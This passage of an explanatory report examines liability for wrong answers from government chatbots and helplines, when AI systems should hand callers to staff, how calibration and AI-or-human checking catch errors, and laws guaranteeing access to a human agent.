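Compensation for careless advice would avoid some of these problems, because in principle it puts people in the position they would have been in without the false statement and doesn't have to give them whatever the official promised. Richmond might have received little on that basis. He lost $3,993 in pension, but in 1986 he earned about $7,400 more than his average over the previous four years, though he had to work longer hours for it. Congress has ruled this out too, because the federal law that allows people to sue over wrongs by government employees excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

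Someone who acts on bad advice often does the damage herself, for example by working overtime or missing a deadline, whereas in Michigan the state seized claimants' property.

### Tax advice in Canada and official promises in England

*Moffatt* does not seem to help Canadians misled by the government about tax. After auditors found how often the tax helpline gave wrong answers, David Rotfleisch, a tax lawyer, told The Canadian Press that misadvised callers "have no recourse". The Income Tax Act makes taxpayers responsible for filing an accurate return, whatever the helpline told them, though Rotfleisch said misadvised callers won't face penalties for gross negligence.

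This is one lawyer's view, given to a reporter, and it is less harsh than it sounds when the only cost is the tax itself. A woman wrongly told she owes nothing would have owed the same tax if the clerk had answered correctly. Her losses are the interest, any penalty, and the cost of anything she did because of the advice, such as selling an asset this year instead of next. She can ask for relief from interest and penalties, but if Rotfleisch is right, she has no remedy for the early sale.

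In England, someone misled by a public body can argue that they had a legitimate expectation, the principle that a public body should keep a clear promise unless it has a good enough reason to break it. Courts usually look for a clear, unqualified statement, and a successful claimant can normally get the decision set aside but not damages. Which? explained that such claims are hard to win in tax cases, and doubted that anyone could hold the tax authority to an answer from GOV.UK Chat.

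An English claimant might instead sue for negligent misstatement, which is much the same wrong as in *Moffatt*. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI (Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce thinks liability is more likely if an organisation presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf or publishes its output without adequate oversight. A government chatbot under an official logo fits this description well. The carelessness may lie in how people designed, tested and released the system. But the statement doesn't bind courts, and according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft left out public law, which includes legitimate expectation.

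### Inviting reliance and warning against it

Many of these arguments depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer, and organisations use disclaimers to make reliance look unreasonable. The UK taskforce's work suggests that disclaimers can be useful practical safeguards, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. They can also give users an honest warning. A city testing a chatbot should tell people that the chatbot makes mistakes, and a user who only wants to know which office issues a permit can take the risk.

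In March 2024, the disclaimer on the MyCity page conflicted with the page's description of its chatbot. The page said the chatbot was "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", but a small note said it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The note advised users to check answers against the links provided, but the chatbot often gave none. A restaurant owner who wanted to check an answer about cash would then have had to find the rule herself, even though the city had built the chatbot to find such rules for her.

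A general warning also applies equally to every answer, so it gives the owner no reason to check the answer on cash more carefully than one about opening hours. The chatbot saves her little time if she checks every answer, but without any checking the warning protects only the city.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, suggests looking at how the organisation has set up its chatbot, including its branding, the questions it invites, and whether it applies rules to a user's own circumstances. Someone who gets a personalised answer inside her own account has more reason to rely on it than someone who asks a public web page for office hours. On this view, a disclaimer is one piece of evidence among several, which seems better than letting it settle the matter.

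*Moffatt* offers only partial support, because Rivers considered a link to the right policy but no warning on the chatbot itself. A Munich court's ruling in June 2026 is more relevant. Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. The ruling concerned harm to the publishers, who had not relied on the summaries, so it doesn't establish that a user who ignored a warning could recover her losses.

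A disclaimer is hardest to defend when it covers faults the organisation already knows about. In the chatbot's first weeks, New York could fairly say that it didn't know where the chatbot would go wrong. After the reporters' tests, the city knew that the answers on cash, tips and vouchers were unreliable, and it could have blocked those subjects or linked to the correct page until it had fixed the answers. The city told users much less than it knew when it warned that the chatbot "may occasionally" be inaccurate.

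Suppliers also use disclaimers. Mondaq's *Public Sector Due Diligence On AI Systems Needs To Improve* describes a company whose chatbot advises carers of seriously ill relatives, apparently on behalf of British central government and many local authorities. The company disclaimed responsibility for the advice in its privacy notice. If a council using the chatbot did the same, a carer who missed out on a benefit could have no one to hold accountable.

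### Bills in New York

A bill in New York's state legislature would limit this defence. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar anyone who runs a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially wrong information that causes a user financial loss, even if users are told that they are talking to a machine. The bill expressly covers government entities and excludes developers that only license their technology, so it would have made New York City, but probably not Microsoft, responsible for MyCity.

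The operator would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially made good the user's loss within 30 days of hearing about the harm. This would give a city a reason to read complaints quickly and pass them to someone who can act. It would also limit the cost of honest mistakes, which partly addresses the Supreme Court's concern about public funds. But the financial protection covers only users, so it would not help the waiter who lost his tips. It is also unclear whether a ban on disclaimers would override any immunity a public body already has, since immunity protects a city even if it never posted a warning.

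The 2025 state budget drew on the bill's rules for companion chatbots, which simulate personal relationships (New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*). The part on wrong information did not advance with them, and BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists the bill as in committee in January 2026. A second bill would let users sue for their actual losses when a chatbot gives advice reserved for licensed professionals, again even if the operator had warned them that the chatbot wasn't human, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 (LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)).

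## Experiments on spotting errors and handing over to a person

Liability rules apply after someone has lost money by following a wrong answer. An agency can prevent some of these losses by handing doubtful questions to staff or by checking the AI system's answers. Researchers tested both approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly outside government.

### When a handover is worth the cost

Suppose a caller asks an AI system a question, and a wrong answer would cost her $400. A member of staff could take over for $8 of working time, but staff get 5% of such questions wrong too. Handing her over pays if

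(*p* − *s*) × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the estimated chance that the system is wrong, *s* is the staff member's own error rate, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of staff time. Since $8 is 2% of $400, the system should hand over when its chance of error is more than 2 percentage points above the staff member's, which here means above 7%. At 10%, a handover saves $20 in expected losses for $8. At 6%, it saves only $4.

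DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule that leaves out staff errors, because their model assumes the human's decision is always correct. With the figures above, their rule would hand over any question with more than a 2% chance of error. That assumption would be badly wrong on Canada's tax helpline, where staff gave inaccurate answers to 44% of the auditors' general questions about benefits. At that rate, and with the same costs, a handover would be worthwhile only if the chatbot had more than a 46% chance of being wrong, so escalation is worth more when staff are better trained.

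The threshold also depends on whose losses the agency counts. If most of the $400 falls on the caller and the agency counts only $40 of it, the threshold rises from 7% to 25%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, estimated the loss from an error as the business a company would lose when customers left. On that basis, a human review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. Even with perfect reviewers, the rule would then leave most doubtful cases to the AI. Taxpayers can't switch to another tax agency, so an agency that measured its losses this way would count almost no loss from errors and would hardly ever hand a caller over to a person.

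Callers bear some of the cost of a handover too. If a caller has to wait an hour for staff and values that hour at $20, the handover costs $28 in total and the threshold becomes 12%.

### How overconfidence defeats the rule

A system needs an estimate of *p* for each question, unless it relies on trigger words, as some emergency centres do. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is. Sánchez (2026) did this in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* with flagship models from six companies, which answered 41 questions about invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right only about 82% of the time.

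A helpline that trusted such a model would estimate a 2% chance of error on almost every call and so hand over almost none. Over 1,000 calls, about 180 wrong answers at $400 each would cost callers $72,000. Sending all 1,000 calls to staff would cost $28,000: $8,000 in staff time and $20,000 in losses from 50 staff errors.

Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more useful confidence estimates. When it had only the relevant documents to search, it was right on 95% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 69% of the others. Handing over everything below 90% would have sent 26 of its 123 answers to a person, including 8 of its 13 errors. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence. That share fell to about 50% when the answers were marked differently, so the exact figure is unreliable.

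DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the bias in models' estimates of their own accuracy varies too much for an agency to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. They gave eight models tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on spotting toxic comments. A tax agency would therefore have to test a model's confidence on each subject, since a model that looks well calibrated overall could still be overconfident about capital gains.

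Even with a good estimate, a model may misjudge when to escalate. In the same study, the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and, in some runs, that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating. With that ratio, the best policy was to escalate whenever the likely accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without the ratio, and 87% of the time with the ratio and more reasoning.

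A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so almost every time after training on worked examples of the calculation. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up a figure and used that. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own chance of error.

### Calibration and abstention in recent models

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an average score of 0.1875.

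Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Within each family, larger models scored better, so an agency that chooses a smaller model to save money may get a less reliable signal of which answers should go to a person.

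On some tasks, a model's confidence is misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess authors' ages from their writing. Three of the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so a rule that sent their least confident answers to staff would have tended to send correct answers and miss errors. Guessing ages is very different from giving tax advice, but an agency shouldn't assume that a model's confidence is informative until it has checked.

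Bachar and colleagues trained a separate program to predict when a moderation model was wrong. The program uses the probability the model gives each possible label, the model's stated confidence, and whether its output flagged a problem with the evidence or the policy. The researchers report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing methods.

The distinction between missing evidence and an unclear policy would be useful in a benefits office too. If a claimant hasn't said whether she lives with a partner, someone can ask her, but if the guidance doesn't cover her situation, a policy official has to decide. But a program that makes this distinction needs many past answers that people have already marked right or wrong, and few agencies have published evidence that they collect these.

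A system abstains when it declines to answer because its answer may be wrong. Models used to be poor at this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason reduced their abstention by an average of 24%. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, reported in November of that year that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones on its hard factual questions. The current version of that test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, yet the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 54 on a scale where zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

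The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. But a model could get 0% by refusing everything, and Argon's absence from the top three on the overall score implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. That much caution may suit a benefits line with staff available. It helps callers less if the system can't transfer them to a person after declining to answer, as with GOV.UK Chat.

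### Using a second AI as a checker

An agency can also have one AI system check another's answers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. An AI checker may also miss that an answer on tax-free childcare has left out the income limit. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined results might also have included many correct passages that someone would have to recheck.

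Repeated sampling needs only one model. The agency asks it the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. This multiplies the running cost and catches an error only if the answers vary. New York's MyCity chatbot wrongly told ten reporters in a row that landlords could refuse housing vouchers, so a check based on agreement would have passed that answer.

Checking an answer against its sources can be very effective, but only if the check is thorough. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs against companies' financial statements and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Looking up one line at random would have caught 15%, so the model had some ability to pick out suspicious figures. An agency that limited it to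 three lookups to save money would have missed about half the errors.

Nine lookups were enough because each brief had nine lines to check. An answer about benefits has no fixed list of things to check, and the rule that makes it wrong may be on a page that neither the first system nor the checker opened. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, also points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning while containing only statements from that source.

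### Errors that models share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges share errors when they choose the better of two responses. They express the result as the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

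where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Five small open models, each prompted in two different ways to make ten judges, had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

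If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on nearly 5%, so the second judge will catch only about two in five of the first one's errors.

Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But in later tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another. Adding weaker models to the panel made its errors more independent, but a majority vote of the larger panel was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three strong models alone.

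Another design uses a cheap model first and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two fast classifiers backed by language models, using answers and essays that people had already marked. When Jev, one of the classifiers, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Even with ideally chosen thresholds, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It could still save an agency money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifiers.

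Pooling worked better for Litvak because one system's flag was enough to count as a catch, whereas a vote needs a majority. An agency that wants to catch as many errors as possible should act on any flag and accept more false alarms. Hossain and colleagues also recommend testing judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. For a tax chatbot, someone who knows tax law has to write those answers.

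### How often people catch the AI's mistakes

People miss many errors even without AI. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in scientific manuscripts, and training helped little. The best AI system in Litvak's test found 71%, though that test used different papers and different errors.

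*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for public services. The researchers gave difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions to caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people claim benefits such as food assistance. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. Others saw suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy the researchers had set at anywhere from 53% to 100%. Chatbots that were at least 96% accurate raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 points, to about 76%.

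The caseworkers therefore did much better with a good chatbot, but about 20 points worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some wrong ones. On easy questions, where caseworkers working alone did best, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. An agency that adds a reviewer to a very accurate system should measure whether the reviewer improves the final answers.

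Earlier medical experiments had documented automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably prevent such errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial with 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

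The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Caseworkers would probably also correct fewer errors if they could approve a suggestion with one click but had to fill in a long form to change it, especially if managers also measured their speed, as the Canadian tax agency did.

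Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with help from an AI, on cases where the AI was unsure. When the AI was right, people who saw only the evidence it had found, and not its verdict, were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without its help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64% and 62%. No other form of assistance in the study improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A clerk checking a chatbot's draft could likewise read the official passages and form a view before seeing the draft.

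All of this assumes the reviewer reads the output. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment of someone's care needs. The summary "called out something completely different", and she discovered this only by reading it. If she hadn't, the person might have received the wrong care plan.

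The account is second-hand and gives no details of the mistake. The person whose care was at stake probably could not have caught it, because a care plan based on the wrong summary would have looked like an ordinary professional judgement. Lyu and colleagues also found that councils seldom consider near misses when they assess their AI tools, so there would be little record of similar errors that nobody caught.

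Close reading gets harder to sustain as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At the first rate, a social worker who read 20 summaries a week would receive one with invented content about every three and a half weeks. After dozens of good summaries, she has reason to start skimming. Experiments in which a third of the suggestions are wrong can't show how well people catch errors when they are this rare.

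### What a clean audit can rule out

An agency that can't review every answer can check a random sample. If it checks *n* answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is because, with an error rate of *p*, the chance that *n* random answers contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. For a service that takes 2.9 million calls a year, that is up to 29,000 wrong answers. To rule out more than 2,900 wrong answers a year, the agency would need 3,000 checks with no errors, which would take about 500 hours at ten minutes each. If the 300 checks are spread evenly over ten subjects, each subject gets 30, so the error rate on any one subject could still be almost 10%.

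The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error in the sample, which the experiments on reviewers make doubtful. An agency can measure the share of errors auditors catch by planting known wrong answers in the sample. If auditors catch 60% of them and find no other errors in 300 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or 48,000 wrong answers. The planted answers should include omissions, since these seem the hardest to spot.

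The sample also has to include answers that no automated check has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under the US food assistance programme. Even when the simulated AI found every error it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review raised that number to 27, because staff could find kinds of error that the AI couldn't detect. These results depend on the rates the researchers assumed, but the reasoning applies to any agency that audits only flagged answers or complaints.

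### Whether benchmarks score the handover

A buyer comparing customer-service agents would want to know how often each one hands over the right cases to a person. Artificial Analysis lists two relevant benchmarks. τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support where both the agent and the customer must act to fix a problem. τ³-Banking tests whether an agent can find the right information in a large collection of documents and complete a multi-step banking request. The firm describes both in terms of resolving the request and doesn't mention handover or speech.

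If a benchmark gives credit only for resolved requests, an agent that correctly hands staff a case beyond its authority scores no better than one that fails. Such scores could lead buyers to favour agents that avoid handing callers to staff, much as high containment rates do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do score the decision to escalate, but their tests involve a single yes-or-no prediction with no conversation. A fuller test would also check whether the caller reached the right team and whether the summary given to staff was accurate.

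A voice test would also need callers with a range of accents, as in test calls to emergency lines, because an agent that scores well in text may still fail to recognise a spoken request for a person. A missed handover may matter more on the phone than in a chat, because callers can't click on a source to check an answer.

The study of Atlanta's 311 chatbot gives some idea of what users want from a handover. Zhou and colleagues analysed 144 survey comments and interviewed 16 people, most of them active in their communities. One resident asked for a live agent inside the chat for when the chatbot "starts going wonky". Another had looked up how to get a business licence, received a link to general information instead of the updated procedure, and had to phone 311 for the answer. A third had learned more about the city's licence rules by talking to a 311 representative, because the answers raised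 further questions.

Residents also wanted to be able to escalate problems after the chat ended. One suggested that when a case was overdue, the system should tell the resident and ask an agent to get in touch. A city council member who heard about a damaged sidewalk at a community meeting made it a priority, but chatbot reports had no clear route to anyone who could do that. The researchers suggest showing residents how many neighbours have reported the same problem, so that they can jointly press the city to act. A benchmark that stops when the chat ends would count a sidewalk report as a success once the chatbot opened a case, even if the city later closed the case without sending anyone.

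## Laws that guarantee access to a person

Atlanta's residents wanted a live agent inside the city's chat, but the city didn't have to provide one. From 1 January 2027, when a customer asks a large company for a person, California will require the company to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment for a call within one business day. The law doesn't apply to public agencies. The main rules on automation in government give people a right to human review of decisions, but seldom help those who get wrong information by phone or chat.

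### California's 15-minute rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on 28 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. During business hours, a company must let customers ask for an agent with an ordinary command, such as a menu choice or a spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer a callback from an agent at a specific time within one business day. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. After the customer reaches an agent, the company must try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and total waiting time, including time in escalation queues, to an hour.

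A customer doesn't have to show that the chatbot was wrong, so the right to reach a person covers bad information as well as decisions about her account. But it applies only if she asks for a person, and a customer who believes a plausible error has no reason to ask.

The 15 minutes is closer to a target than a guarantee. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, and the law excuses delays caused by emergencies and outages. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether each neglected customer is a separate violation, so the maximum fine for failing 1,000 customers could be about $10 million or an amount trivial for a business of this size. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but National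 Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* suggests that they might base a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law on a violation.

### Whom the California law leaves out

The law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, wherever they are based, when they serve customers who live in California. It covers only services that customers pay for. It exempts credit bureaus, and phone and water services that comply with the state's service standards. It also exempts hospitals, even for billing and appointments, although the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had listed healthcare among the areas where an endless loop of automated replies does the most harm.

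AB 1609 gives no rights to a Californian who phones the state about unemployment benefits. It probably wouldn't cover a large contractor running the phone line for the state either, because claimants don't pay for the service. State agencies have a weaker duty under a separate 2024 law, SB 896. An agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with people about services or benefits must disclose this and explain how to contact a human employee. SB 896 sets no time limit for reaching an employee, so an agency could give out a phone number that hardly anyone gets through on.

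California's limits would be hard for a public agency to meet. At the Social Security Administration, the average time on hold in fiscal 2025 was almost four times the 15-minute limit. Its average callback would have been quick enough if the agency had given each caller a specific time, but the agency cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, which would break the rule.

### New York City's proposed rule

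New York City's consumer protection department proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rule would cover old phone menus and scripted chatbots as well as language models.

A business would have to offer a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line for a human. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, it could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a way to leave a message and get a reply by a stated time. If it offered none of these, the city would presume that it was acting deceptively and unconscionably, and the business would have to rebut the presumption. California's law has no such presumption, so prosecutors there must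 show that a company's effort was inadequate.

The blog Chatbots Behaving Badly describes a public comment from someone who spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's automated phone system while trying to leave a message. The commenter just wanted voicemail and didn't ask for a human.

The proposal also covers wrong answers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) quotes a ban on advertising customer service while giving "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". The same clause prohibits "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their inquiries. It is unclear from the quoted wording whether a single wrong answer would violate the ban.

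New York City's proposed rule would not bind the city itself, because it defines "customer service" as help from a merchant to a consumer about a sale or purchase, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. The city's MyCity chatbot, which told restaurants they could refuse cash, was a free public service, so it would have fallen outside this definition. Airlines and national banks would also be exempt because they answer to federal regulators, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026), though the National Law Review article treats the position of banks as unsettled.

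Fines under New York City's rule would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation within two years. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) advised companies to comment before the city settled the final text. Legal 500 gives 18 December as the deadline for comments.

### What repeat contacts reveal

Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. The proposal's record-keeping rules would partly address this by requiring a business to count, at least once a year, the automated contacts resolved without a transfer to a human and the contacts from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The first count measures containment, and the second can expose false containment because customers whose problems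 remain unsolved often come back.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 contacts and 800 end without a transfer. In 18% of those 800, the customer returns within 72 hours. Some would have returned anyway with a new question, so the company needs to know how often customers come back after the chatbot has solved their problem. The share of contained contacts that failed is then

*f* = (*r* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*),

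where *r* is the overall return rate, *b* is the return rate among customers with solved problems and *h* is the rate among those with unsolved ones. If *b* is 6% and *h* is 50%, *f* is about 27%. The chatbot contained 80% of contacts but resolved only about 58%.

The result depends heavily on how many dissatisfied customers give up. If all of them returned, *f* would be about 13%, but if only a quarter did, it would be 63%. A company could estimate *h* by phoning a sample of customers and asking whether they still had the problem.

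This method fails for plausible errors. A customer who believes a wrong answer is about as likely to return within three days as one who got the right answer, so *h* is close to *b* and the return rate barely changes. Three days is also too short for many public services. A claimant may discover a mistake only when next month's payment arrives, and a taxpayer may take a year. The service must also recognise the customer to link her contacts, which is difficult if she switches from chat to phone or if the service separates its records from people's identities to protect their privacy, as GOV.UK Chat does.

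The rule's interaction logs would show which customers reached a person and which joined a queue or got an alternative. But *Chatbots Behaving Badly* points out that the logs would not show whether that person fixed the problem.

### Rights to human review of government decisions

Public agencies face different laws, most of which start from a decision about a particular person.

| Rules | Start date | What they cover | Wrong information by phone or chat |
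|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | May 2018 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Not covered |
| UK replacement, Articles 22A–22D | February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Users must know they are dealing with AI |
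| EU AI Act, human oversight | December 2027 for most public-service uses | High-risk systems, such as those assessing benefit claims | Mostly not covered |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | April 2019 | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Not covered for general information |
| US federal policy, memorandum M-25-21 | April 2026 for its main safeguards | AI that is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects | Usually not covered |

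Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. A welfare agency would normally rely on an authorising law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article explicitly grants a right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent. A welfare claimant's right to human intervention therefore depends on national law.

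The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the prohibition, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. Organisations must instead tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A worker who opens a case for a few seconds before the computer closes it, as happened in Michigan, should not count as meaningfully involved.

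Neither version helps a parent if GOV.UK Chat gives her wrong information about tax-free childcare, because Chat hasn't made a decision about her. Data protection law gives her the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a wrong income figure in an agency's file. But that right doesn't cover a false statement about the childcare rules, because the statement isn't personal data.

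The AI Act's disclosure duty covers conversations as well as decisions. Since 2 August 2026, suppliers have had to design chatbots and voice agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't require a handover to staff. The human oversight rules for high-risk systems are stricter, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them by 16 months for uses such as assessing benefit claims and prioritising emergency calls. Once they apply, an agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the system's design must help these overseers stay aware of automation bias. The rules don't entitle a caller to speak to an overseer.

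Canada's directive assigns each system to one of four levels based on its potential impact, and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Agencies must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. These requirements would not help someone who gets a wrong general answer about a tax credit from a chatbot.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies can waive this requirement in some cases, and it doesn't apply to state agencies such as the one that ran Michigan's fraud system.

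California's privacy rules for businesses are also limited to decisions. From 1 January 2027, a company that replaces human judgement with automation in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, according to Simpson Thacher's *California Privacy, Cybersecurity, And AI Update* (2025). Californian customers will therefore have one right against automated decisions and another, under AB 1609, to reach a person about anything else. Neither set of rules requires the state's public agencies to provide these rights.

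Focusing on decisions is practical because a decision usually has a date, a record and an identifiable effect, so a reviewer knows what to reconsider. An answer given by phone may leave no record. But an agency that records chats and automated calls could let people ask for a review of an answer, if it can find the conversation.

### The case against a fixed time limit

The bill that became AB 1609 originally gave companies five minutes to provide a live representative, according to the office of its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that this was too rigid and that enforcement gaps undermined the bill's goals.

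The state's chamber of commerce led a coalition against the bill. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) warned that time limits would rush agents into errors, put them under stress and compromise data security. An agent in a hurry might skip an identity check, for example. In a May letter, it added that compliance would be costly and service would get worse.

Agents might hurry if more callers ask for a person. Suppose 17 agents each spend 10 minutes on a call, and so can handle 102 calls an hour between them. A new law makes it easier to ask for a person, and requests rise from 100 an hour to 120. The queue then grows by 18 people an hour, and after about 85 minutes a new caller faces a 15-minute wait. The company could meet the demand by hiring three more agents or by cutting each call to eight and a half minutes. Shorter calls would require no hiring, but they could lead to more errors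 if agents had been using the lost minute and a half to check the rule.

The Canadian tax agency's performance scores already rewarded short calls more than accurate answers. An agency or company that adopts a time limit should therefore also measure accuracy.

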